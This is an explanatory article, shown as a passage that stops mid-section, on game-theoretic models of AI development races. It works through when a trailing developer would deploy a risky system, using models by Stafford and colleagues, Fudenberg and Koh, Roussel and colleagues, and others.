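# Caution and haste by trailing AI developers when catching up could cause a catastrophe

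## What choice does a developer that is behind in an AI race face?

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first with an AI system capable enough to bring a lasting commercial, political or military advantage. The leading developer is the one with the most capable technology, or the best knowledge of it, and any competitor below that level is a trailing developer. Economists have for decades modelled patent races and arms races, which also have leaders and laggards. An AI race is more complicated because the technology might cause a disaster that ruins every competitor, including those that had no part in causing it. Most research on how this changes the trailing developer's choices uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide.

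Suppose an AI company is about a year behind its rival and has a system it could deploy today. Its engineers think deployment would give it a decent chance of overtaking the leader, but also perhaps a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that would harm everyone, including both companies. Another year of testing would make the system much safer, but the leader may well have won by then. The company can deploy the system now, keep it in the lab and develop the next one as fast as possible, slow down, let the leader go first and learn from whatever goes wrong, or give up.

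The US government once faced a choice of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations later turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany was building one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of risky technology races, opens with this episode. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about AI, that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of a system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

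### Using a system and developing one

Researchers use "racing" to describe two different decisions. One is whether to use a risky version of the technology now or wait until it is better understood. In the game that Stafford and colleagues analyse, each player has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, each player decides whether to attempt an implementation, which means building a version of the technology and trying to win the race with it. For example, a player might mass-produce a new autonomous drone and threaten a rival with it. A player can use the most capable version its knowledge allows, use a weaker version it understands better, or do nothing. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

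The other decision is how fast to develop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing, the maximum speed). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the progress it has made since, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. The model also includes a safety threshold, the capability level that current safety research and institutions can handle without risk of disaster. This threshold rises at a steady rate that is slower than racing. Pacing means advancing the frontier no faster than the threshold. Shortly before the paper was written, in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

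A company chooses both how fast to develop AI and how careful to be with the AI it has. It could develop at full speed and release nothing, or develop slowly and be reckless with what it has. Some models combine these choices into one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each of two states either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its victory turns into a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing in this model is closer to developing carefully than to stopping.

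### What goes into the models

Each of these models has to specify what a developer gains by winning and what it suffers if a rival wins. Stafford and colleagues assign a value of 0 to victory, −1 to a shared disaster, and −e to a rival's victory, where e is between 0 and 1. They call e "enmity", and it measures how bad losing is for a developer. Britain would hardly mind if the United States perfected a new weapon first, so its e would be small, while Russia's would be large. Keeping e below 1 excludes any player that would rather see everyone ruined than see a rival win.

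*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives a numerical example that falls right at that limit. The United States is about to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad would build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. But if the whole 20 percent were the chance of a Chinese victory without any accident, and the government considered that half as bad as losing control, the two options would be equally bad, since half of 20 is 10.

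Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, on which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the size of the winner's advantage, and C can be larger than 1. On the 0-to-−1 scale, a safe loss is then worth −W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (C = 1), a safe loss is worth −0.5. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad (C = 9), a safe loss is worth −0.1. The value of a safe loss can therefore be close to 0 either because the rival's victory would be bearable or because a catastrophe would be so much worse.

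In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish line. Firms earn profits continuously, and a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered the harm to the rest of society.

The capability gap is how far the trailing developer is behind the leader. Roussel and colleagues calculate the odds of winning from this gap. With one modest gap and their setting for low technological uncertainty, the leader wins 73 percent of the time when both states are careful. If the trailing state races while the leader stays careful, the trailing state's chance of winning rises from 27 percent to 62 percent, but there is a chance of about 9 percent that it wins and its system causes a catastrophe. Developers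 may also misjudge the gap or not know it at all. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public.

Waiting is useful only if developers learn in the meantime. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, each player has a fixed, independent chance of moving up one level of knowledge each period, so a trailing player can catch up by luck. At a chance of 25 percent, which they use in some calculations, one step takes four periods on average. More knowledge makes a given version of the technology safer to use, and at the top level the danger disappears. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the safety threshold rises over time whatever the firms do, and it is the same for both, as if all safety research were public.

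### Danger that adds up over time

Using a risky system once carries a one-time risk, but other dangers last for as long as a dangerous technology exists. Modellers describe these lasting dangers with a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without disaster is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. Over five years it is about 45 percent. IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives a general rule that also covers changing rates. The chance of survival is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. Twelve months at 0.01 make H = 0.12, which again gives a chance of disaster of about 11 percent.

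*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A step risk spikes around a single event, such as creating the first superintelligence. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster is a state risk. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the rate is positive and either stays constant or rises with the distance between them. A pause that begins above the threshold therefore does not make the world safe immediately. If the frontier is two units above the threshold and the threshold rises by half a unit a year, the danger lasts for four years after everyone stops. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025)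 criticise earlier work on growth and catastrophe for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which is wrong if a risky technology already exists.

### What the rival will do

A developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the idea with two states that can each hold back or race. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the state on the left.

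| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Katzke and Futerman print the numbers in the two lopsided cells the other way round. On the usual reading that would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their own description of the game.)

If both states hold back, each gets 10, and a state that races alone gets only 2, so neither has a reason to race. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that stops alone gets 0, so neither has a reason to stop. A game with these two equilibria is called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. If a state that races alone gets 12 instead of 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 10. *Against racing to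 AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma to reject it.

Which of the two games an AI race resembles depends partly on the chance of disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows this with a calculation. It values mutual restraint at 0, victory at W and disaster at −D, and p is the chance that the winning system causes the disaster. (Roussel and colleagues use W differently.) Building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, so p must be below W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as victory is good, this threshold is 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent. Above the threshold, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, and mutual racing remains one. The equilibria show where play could settle, but Roussel and colleagues stress that finding them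 does not predict what the other side will do.

A real race also has many rounds, and a full strategy has to cover every position that might come up. Modellers usually keep this manageable by using Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the race. Suppose that in Stafford and colleagues' game one player starts at knowledge level 2 and the other at level 1. Until somebody reaches level 3, a strategy only has to specify what to do when ahead, when behind, and when tied at level 2. One of the eighteen possible strategies is to use nothing when ahead or behind, and the weaker, safer version when tied.

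Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, defend the restriction to Markov strategies as the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and as a way to reduce the number of equilibria. They summarise it as "bygones are bygones". But in an AI race, a developer that follows a Markov strategy treats a rival at a given level the same way whether the rival got there by patient work or by breaking a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also examine strategies with memory.

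### Whose system is dangerous

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the more pessimistic argument that the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy. The loss is the same for every player, so it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Wioletta Dziuda made the same point to UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In her 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms in a large enough market race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

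The cancellation works only if the developer's decision does not change the chance of disaster, p. The LessWrong post assumes that only the first superintelligence matters and that every builder's system is equally risky, so joining a race against a rival that is building anyway does not change p. In the comments, the poster acknowledges that the game changes if a loser's system can also cause the disaster.

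How much danger a trailing developer creates depends on whose work can cause a disaster. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, any developer's attempt can cause one. A trailing player that uses the most capable version it can build runs the same risk per attempt as a leader that does so, as long as neither has reached the top level of knowledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's capability creates danger. If that capability is 10 and the safety threshold is 8, the hazard rate is the same whether the trailing firm is at 3 or at 9. Advice to a trailing developer based on one of these assumptions can be wrong under the other.

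Some real dangers fit the first assumption better. Stafford and colleagues mention an AI adviser that misreads intelligence data and recommends a pre-emptive strike, and a cyberweapon that criminals steal and use against everyone. Neither requires the most advanced system in the world. Katzke and Futerman's concern, loss of control over a machine more powerful than national armies, would probably arise first at the frontier. Roussel and colleagues fall somewhere in between. In their model, a trailing state's carelessness matters only if that state wins the race. They list this as a limitation of the model, because a state that has lost might go on to build a superintelligence of its own.

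## When does a trailing developer use a system it does not yet understand?

In the game described by Stafford and colleagues, any player's attempt can cause the shared disaster, so a trailing developer has to compare the danger it would create with the danger of losing. The game appears in a November 2022 draft marked preliminary and is small enough to work through by hand.

### One period of the game

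At the start of each period, the developers see each other's knowledge level and simultaneously choose what to use. A developer at level 2 can use a version of capability 2, a version of capability 1, or nothing, while a developer at level 1 can use capability 1 or nothing. If the period passes without a victory or a disaster, each developer below level 3 moves up with probability α, and the next period begins. An attempt does not change α, so a developer learns nothing from a failed one.

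An attempt can end in victory, disaster or no result. There is no result if, for example, a new weapon fails in combat, or works but does not intimidate the rival. The chance of disaster depends on how close the developer is to the limit of its knowledge. It is δ0 if the developer uses the most capable version it can build, and a smaller δ1 if it uses a version one level below. The reasoning is that developers have had the least time to test their most advanced versions. The chance of no result depends only on the capability used. It is σ1 for capability 1 and a smaller σ2 for capability 2. The remaining probability is the chance of victory.

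In one of their illustrations, Stafford and colleagues set δ0 to 0.11, δ1 to 0.01, σ2 to 0.75 and α to 0.01, and let σ1 vary. Their other assumptions then keep σ1 between 0.85 and 0.89. With σ1 at 0.86, the possible attempts look like this:

| Knowledge level | Capability used | Disaster | No result | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| 2 | 2 | 11% | 75% | 14% |

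These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real technology. At level 3, attempts are no longer dangerous and cannot fail. A developer that reaches level 3 alone wins at once. If both reach it together, each has an even chance of winning.

When both developers make an attempt in the same period, the one using the more capable version goes first. The other gets its turn (Stafford and colleagues call it a "shot") only if the first attempt produces no result. If they use the same capability, a coin toss decides the order. A leader at level 2 that uses its full capability therefore always acts before a trailing developer at level 1.

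### The rule for gambling

Suppose the trailing developer is at level 1 and the leader does nothing this period. Let L be the trailing developer's expected loss if it waits. L equals the loss from being beaten, e, times the chance that the rival eventually wins, plus the chance that anyone eventually causes a disaster. The second term needs no multiplier because the model sets the loss from a disaster at 1.

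Waiting gives the developer −L. If it makes an attempt, there is a chance δ0 that it causes a disaster and loses 1. There is a chance σ1 that nothing happens, which leaves it exactly where waiting would have left it, with an expected loss of L. A victory costs it nothing. Its expected payoff from trying is therefore −δ0 − σ1·L, and trying is better than waiting only if

L > δ0/(1 − σ1).

This derivation is a simplified one from the assumptions of Stafford and colleagues, who solve for full equilibria, in which L depends on what both developers will do later.

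With δ0 = 0.11 and σ1 = 0.86, the cut-off for L is 0.11/0.14, or about 0.786. A developer with an L of 0.9 tries, because trying gives it −0.884 and waiting gives it −0.9. A developer with an L of 0.6 waits, because trying would give it −0.626 and waiting gives it −0.6.

Each attempt has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 percent chance of winning the race. A developer that kept trying against an idle leader until the race ended would therefore cause a disaster 79 percent of the time and win 21 percent of the time. These odds set the cut-off, and the developer should gamble only if its prospects from waiting are worse.

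So we learn rather little from the risk per attempt alone. The imagined company a year behind its rival had a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a decent chance of taking the lead. If "decent" means 40 percent, half of all attempts end the race, and the cut-off is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. That company's risk of disaster is almost the same as that of the developer in the table, but it would gamble in many situations where that developer would wait.

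In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the trailing side also has more reason to race than the leader. In their example with a modest gap, a trailing state that races against a careful leader lowers the leader's chance of winning by 35 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 9 points, so it prefers to race if e, on the 0-to-1 scale, is above about 0.26. With a gap twice as large, that threshold falls to about 0.22. The leader then wins 88 percent of the time if both are careful, and it prefers to stay careful even against a racing rival as long as e is below about 0.43. For any e between 0.22 and 0.43, the only equilibrium is one that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the trailing state races and the leader stays careful.

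The rule also depends on failure doing the developer no harm. In the game of Stafford and colleagues, an attempt usually produces no result, which costs no money and provokes nobody. If every attempt instead lowered the developer's payoff by 0.01, a hundredth of the loss from a disaster, the cut-off would rise from 0.786 to 0.857. If failed attempts taught the developer something, the cut-off would fall.

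If the developer moves up to level 2, it can get the same capability from a version it understands better. The chance of disaster per attempt falls from 11 percent to 1 percent, the chance of victory rises from 3 to 13 percent, and the cut-off falls to 0.01/0.14, or about 0.07. The developer that waited at an L of 0.6 would now act. It would also have little reason to use capability 2, which adds one percentage point to its chance of victory and ten to its chance of causing a disaster. More knowledge makes the developer more willing to act but much less dangerous each time it does, so the race as a whole may or may not become safer.

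### Three kinds of trailing developer

Stafford and colleagues compare trailing developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind accept that they can't win. Runners who are neck and neck, however desperate, are unlikely to cheat if they stand a good chance of being caught. Runners a little way behind are the ones to worry about, because they can still win, but only by cutting corners.

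Under this rule, a developer with almost no chance of winning waits because the gamble is poor, not because it is being responsible. If σ1 is 0.88 instead of 0.86, an attempt at level 1 still causes a disaster 11 percent of the time but wins only 1 percent of the time. The cut-off rises to 0.917, so a developer with an L of 0.9, which would have gambled before, now waits. As the chance of victory shrinks towards zero, the cut-off approaches 1, which L can never exceed as long as losing is better than disaster. A developer that waits for this reason may still resent its position as much as any other.

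The chance of catching up lowers L for a developer that waits, by an amount that depends on how long the leader waits to use its own system. Suppose the leader uses nothing until it reaches level 3. Both developers learn at the same rate, so the trailing one has almost an even chance of catching up before then. If they are tied at level 2, both do best to use the weaker version, and with the numbers above each wins about 47 percent of the time, with disaster in the remaining 7 percent. Overall, a trailing developer that waits until it has caught up wins 23 percent of the time, the leader wins 73 percent, and disaster happens in about 3 percent of races. L is then about 0.73e + 0.03. Even if losing were as bad as disaster, L would be only 0.77, and the developer would wait.

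Now suppose the leader uses the weaker version while it is ahead. It has a 13 percent chance of winning in each period, and its attempts end the race in about seven periods on average. The trailing developer, with α at 0.01, needs an average of a hundred periods to move up a level. If it waits, the leader wins 90 percent of the time, and L is about 0.90e + 0.07. When e is 0.9, L is about 0.88, which is above the cut-off. This is the capable but frustrated developer, whose technology is good enough to win with, but the race will almost certainly end before it learns to use that technology safely.

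Faster learning would help the trailing developer, even if the leader learned faster too. If α were 0.25 for both, L at an e of 0.9 would fall from 0.88 to 0.74, and the trailing developer would go back to waiting. Whether it waits therefore depends on how likely it is to learn in time as well as on how far behind it is now.

If the rival is almost certain to win and disasters are otherwise rare, L is close to e, and the rule becomes roughly e × (1 − σ1) > δ0. Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ1, which measures how well the less advanced version performs, "low-tech performance". They find that it can partly substitute for enmity, so a developer with more enmity towards its rival will risk using a worse version. But if e is too low, the developer won't use the version however well it performs, and no amount of enmity will make it use one that performs too poorly. They suggest Russia, which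 has put more effort than other countries into tactical nuclear weapons, as a possible real example of a state that is behind and relies on riskier capabilities.

Developers in the game have a reason to wait because level 3 is perfectly safe. Real technologies may never reach such a level. Stafford and colleagues also examine a version in which a developer that uses everything it has runs the same risk of disaster at level 3 as at lower levels. They expect this change to weaken the incentive to hold back, but report largely similar patterns of risk. They leave out the cost of research and let both sides learn at a fixed rate, so a trailing developer cannot respond to being behind by working harder.

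### Fear of a reckless leader

L includes the chance that the leader causes a disaster. A trailing developer that expects the leader to be reckless therefore loses less by being reckless itself, and if its own attempt succeeds, it ends the race before the leader can do harm. Stafford and colleagues say earlier models of races lack this feature, since players in those models hurry only to win.

The effect can be large. If the leader uses capability 2 in every period and the trailing developer waits, the leader wins 57 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent with the weaker version, and the chance of disaster rises from 7 percent to 41 percent. The table gives L for three ways the leader might behave while ahead, calculated with the numbers above. The trailing developer gambles where L is higher than 0.786.

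| Cost of losing (e) | Leader uses nothing | Leader uses the weaker version | Leader uses its most capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 (gambles) |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.88 (gambles) | 0.93 (gambles) |

(The cut-off moves slightly when both sides use capability 1 in the same period, because a coin toss then decides who goes first. It doesn't change any of the choices in the table.)

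A trailing developer gambles against a careful leader once its e reaches about 0.8, but against a reckless leader about 0.66 is enough. A developer with an e of 0.7 therefore waits if the leader is careful and gambles if the leader is reckless. Fear of a rival's accident has the most effect on a developer that could have accepted the rival's victory, and less on one that hates losing. At an e of 0.9, a developer already gambles against a careful leader, and a reckless leader adds only 0.05 to its L.

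If the leader held back completely, the trailing developer would have no reason to gamble in any row of the table. But the leader can use capability 1 at a 1 percent risk, so its own cut-off is only 0.07. If both sides use nothing, the leader's expected loss from waiting is about 0.23e + 0.03. It will prefer to act whenever e is above about 0.16. In this game, then, a leader rarely has an interest in holding back completely unless the rivalry is very mild.

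The leader may also fear the trailing developer. If it expects its rival to gamble, it has a reason to act sooner and to use its most capable version, since this lets it go first and perhaps win before the rival gets a turn. Recklessness on either side can therefore make the other more reckless. The rule about who goes first strengthens this effect, although Stafford and colleagues expect their results would be qualitatively the same without it, because an earlier victory would still prevent a rival's later disaster.

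Stafford and colleagues check how much of the danger comes from fear of the leader's accidents by considering accidents that mainly harm the state that causes them. Their example is the American military's rapid switch from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. If the leader's accidents don't hurt the trailing developer, it has no reason to pre-empt them, but it still wants to win. The main results still hold in this case, so although fear makes a gamble more attractive, rivalry alone can be enough to prompt one.

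### How bad is losing?

Much in the table depends on e, which is how much a competitor loses if a rival wins safely. The scale comes from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In that model, a competitor that wins safely gets 1, a disaster leaves everyone with 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. When e is 1, a rival's safe victory is worth no more to a competitor than a disaster. Nobody has measured e for a real government or company, and writers on AI disagree about whether it is close to 1 or close to 0.

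Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made a well-known case for a high value of e in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so that in a race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argues that this defeat could be permanent, unlike the lost wars from which countries have recovered. 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* reproduces a passage in which he imagines a dictator with millions of robotic police, AI systems that examine every citizen for signs of dissent, and an army programmed to obey one person. Such a dictator would not have to fear the coups and rebellions that threatened past ones. If the defeat could never be reversed, the loss would last as long as a disaster's,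 and e could be close to 1.

Critics of racing accept part of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable because superintelligence could aid coercion and manipulation. *Against racing to AGI* grants that a hostile state able to dominate all others would be a grave threat to national security even if it never set up a totalitarian regime.

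Aschenbrenner wrote for Americans, who were ahead, and wanted the United States to keep a lead, part of which it could use to improve safety. He did not recommend gambling from behind. But a Chinese official who expected permanent American domination could fear defeat for the same reasons and assign an equally high e to an American victory. An official following the rule would then gamble if China had a capable system and little hope of catching up.

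Many people who expect a decisive advantage also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces the next AI systems. The leader might then learn much faster than the trailing developer, but Stafford and colleagues give both the same α. If the leader's α were 0.04 and the trailing developer's stayed at 0.01, L at an e of 0.9 would rise from 0.69 to 0.83, even against a leader that used nothing before level 3. The trailing developer would gamble because waiting would no longer give it much chance of catching up.

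Read literally, the slogan "Better dead than Red" means that e is greater than 1, a case that Stafford and colleagues exclude. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, interpret the slogan more mildly, as the view that losing to an adversary was worse than *risking* nuclear war. A government can hold that view with an e well below 1 if the risk is small enough and the chance of winning is high enough.

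*Against racing to AGI* contains the most detailed case that losing would be less terrible than this. It mainly argues that the country that gets there first may not be able to dominate the others. Suppose AI advances through many small steps. A country with a system at step 30 might overwhelm one whose best system is at step 15, but a country at step 29 could probably still defend itself. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast a country with better AI can build them. If nobody gains a decisive advantage, the losers avoid domination and may catch up later. The winner also gains less, so e, which measures how much worse losing is than winning, falls.

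The same paper argues that a large lead is hard to keep, because competitors can train their own systems on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation) or steal the model. It rates the security of AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Both possibilities make the trailing developer more likely to catch up and the rival less likely to win, which lowers L in the rule even for a developer whose e stays high.

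Losing might even bring benefits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives both countries in its race a positive payoff. The first to develop the technology gets A, and the other gets B, because it can adopt the technology once it exists. If a disaster would leave both countries with nothing, e is 1 − B/A. A country that expected to get half as much as the winner would have an e of 0.5, which is too low for it to gamble in any of the cases in the table.

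The same formula gives a worrying result for a company that cares only about its own profits, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and expects to be driven out of business if it loses. Its B is zero, so its e is 1. A catastrophe would be far worse for the rest of the world than one AI company's bankruptcy, but it cannot cost this company more than the profits it would lose anyway. Companies run by people who also care about staying alive should have a much lower e.

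*Against racing to AGI* reaches its most forceful point the same way, arguing in a footnote that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's decisive victory. This argument doesn't require the rival to be benevolent or its advantage to be temporary. A government could regard foreign domination as a historic calamity and still put e at 0.1, because extinction would also kill everyone who might one day escape that domination. At 0.1, the trailing developer in the table waits whatever the leader does. But many of the disasters that Stafford and colleagues have in mind, such as a terrorist group obtaining a weapon of mass destruction, are much less severe than extinction. Compared with those, a permanent defeat might well put e close to 1 or above it.

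*Against racing to AGI* also argues that a winner can dominate others only if it stays in control of its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. The paper offers this as a reason to doubt that anyone would gain a decisive advantage, but it can also favour haste. If the leader's project is likely to end in a loss of control, a trailing developer may shift part of the probability of "rival wins" to disaster. A rival's victory adds only e to L and a disaster adds 1, so L goes up. The argument favours restraint if the trailing developer's haste makes the leader hurry, or if its own gamble would be just as dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* relies partly on the first condition, arguing that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponents less likely to race. It takes no position on what a country should do if an opponent is certain to race regardless.

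The evidence favors neither extreme, but the arguments for a low e seem better when the disaster is extinction, and those for a high e when the disaster is limited and the defeat permanent. How much the answer matters depends on the odds of the gamble. With an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory, a developer would gamble only if it believed that losing is nearly as bad as disaster, or that the leader is dangerously reckless. With a 10 percent chance of disaster and a 40 percent chance of victory, an L of just over 0.2 is enough. If a developer with those odds also thought the leader had a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, it would gamble even if it didn't mind losing at all.

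## Is the race safer when the trailing developer catches up?

A trailing developer that catches up understands the technology better, so each of its attempts is less dangerous. But it may start making attempts where it used to wait, and the leader now has a closer rival. Stafford and colleagues weigh these effects by calculating the chance that a race ends in disaster, whoever causes it. They compare a gap, where one developer is at level 2 and the other at level 1, with a tie, where both are at level 2. If the game has several equilibria, they use the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results are best cases. The choice of equilibrium matters most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because developers then hold back only if they expect their rival to do the same.

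### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Whether catching up makes the race safer depends on e(1 − σ1), the harm from losing multiplied by the chance that one attempt with capability 1 ends the race. Proposition 2 in *Safety Not Guaranteed* covers each case.

If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, nobody uses the technology before level 3, and there is no risk in either a gap or a tie. Two tied developers that both wait for level 3 have an even chance of winning, so each has an expected loss of e/2. Under the rule for gambling, using the weaker version is better than waiting only if e/2 > δ1/(1 − σ1), or equivalently e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

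Between 2δ1 and a threshold τ, a tie is riskier than a gap, because the trailing developer waits while it is behind but starts using the weaker version once it has caught up. Above τ, a gap is riskier, because the trailing developer risks using a version it barely understands while it is behind. If it caught up, it would get the same capability from a safer version.

Stafford and colleagues chart these regions by plotting e against 1 − σ1, using the settings of the earlier example (δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75, α = 0.01). There is no risk in a strip along the bottom, a tie is riskier in the middle, and a gap is riskier in the upper right. The border of the upper region slopes downward. Here τ is about 0.11, so the trailing developer gambles if e is above roughly 0.79 when capability 1 ends the race 14 percent of the time, and above roughly 0.94 when it does so 12 percent of the time.

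The chart shows which situation is riskier but not by how much. The totals below follow from the same settings, with σ1 at 0.86.

| Cost of losing (e) | Behaviour below level 3 | Disaster, starting from a gap | Disaster, starting from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nobody uses the technology | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | The leader uses the weaker version, and so do both if tied | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | As above, but the trailing developer gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

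Catching up therefore makes the race much safer in the upper region and hardly more dangerous in most of the middle one. The exception is a narrow band, with e between about 0.14 and 0.16, where a leader uses nothing while it is ahead. There the risk is about 3 percent in a gap and 7 percent in a tie.

A little progress by a developer that starts far behind can be worse than none, because the developer may pass through the dangerous region on its way up. If e is 0.9 and capability 1 ends the race only 12 percent of the time, the trailing developer waits and the total risk is about 8 percent. If that chance of ending the race rises to 14 percent, the developer gambles and the total risk jumps to 41 percent. The risk falls to 7 percent only when the developer reaches capability 2.

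Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition for cases where δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical calculations show the same pattern at high e and high 1 − σ1 for a wide range of other settings. Knowledge comes in whole steps in their model, but they suggest that real competitors may become more careful as the gap shrinks, and they don't think restraint requires an exact tie.

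### How the leader reacts

A leader that expects its rival to gamble has a reason to end the race first, so the shared disaster affects its decision, unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where it cancels out. Stafford and colleagues compare this incentive to preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects a worse situation later.

Sometimes the only change is that the leader stops waiting. Stafford and colleagues give both sides the same e, but suppose a leader with an e of 0.1 faces a much more hostile rival that gambles in every period. If the leader used nothing, its expected loss would be about 0.73, mostly from the rival's accidents. Its cut-off for using the weaker version is 0.07, so it would use that version, though it would have waited against a patient rival.

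Whether the leader also switches to its most capable version depends on how much more effective that version is. In the example with an e of 0.9, the most capable version is barely more effective, so the leader does better with the weaker one even against a gambler. Switching anyway would raise the total risk from 41 to 52 percent.

Stafford and colleagues use different settings in another part of the paper, where the most capable version almost always produces a result (σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05, α = 0.25). With δ0 at 0.1 and e at 0.3, the leader's expected losses are as follows:

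| | Leader uses the weaker version | Leader uses its most capable version |
|---|---|---|
| **Trailing developer waits** | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| **Trailing developer gambles** | 0.249 | 0.114 |

If the rival is patient, the leader slightly prefers the weaker version. If the rival gambles, the leader strongly prefers the most capable version, which goes first and leaves the rival a turn only 5 percent of the time. The total chance of disaster is about 8 percent when the rival waits and the leader uses the weaker version. When the rival gambles, the total is about 11 percent if the leader hurries with the most capable version and about 14 percent if it stays with the weaker one, so in this case the leader's haste makes the world safer.

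### What survives when the assumptions change

Proposition 2 still holds when a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, and when there are more than two competitors. Among three competitors, the race is safest with one leader and two trailing developers if e or 1 − σ1 is low, and with a three-way tie if both are high. For values in between, two leaders and one trailing developer can be safer than either.

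When no level is perfectly safe, there are more gaps to compare. A large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if e and 1 − σ1 are both high, but it is the safest of the three if either is low.

The biggest omission is the cost of effort. If competing were expensive, a state might use a risky technology just to end a race it could no longer afford. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare because a state can usually invest in something else, and they know of no clear historical case of research costs becoming unsustainable.

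In the model, neither developer can end the race by giving up. If one could, Stafford and colleagues would expect effort and corner-cutting to peak just before the trailing developer quit, when a little more of either could decide whether the race continued. They leave this for future work. If they are right, the most dangerous gap would be the one at which the trailing developer is about to drop out.

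### When a close race is the dangerous one

In an older model, a tie is the worst position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a single-round race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

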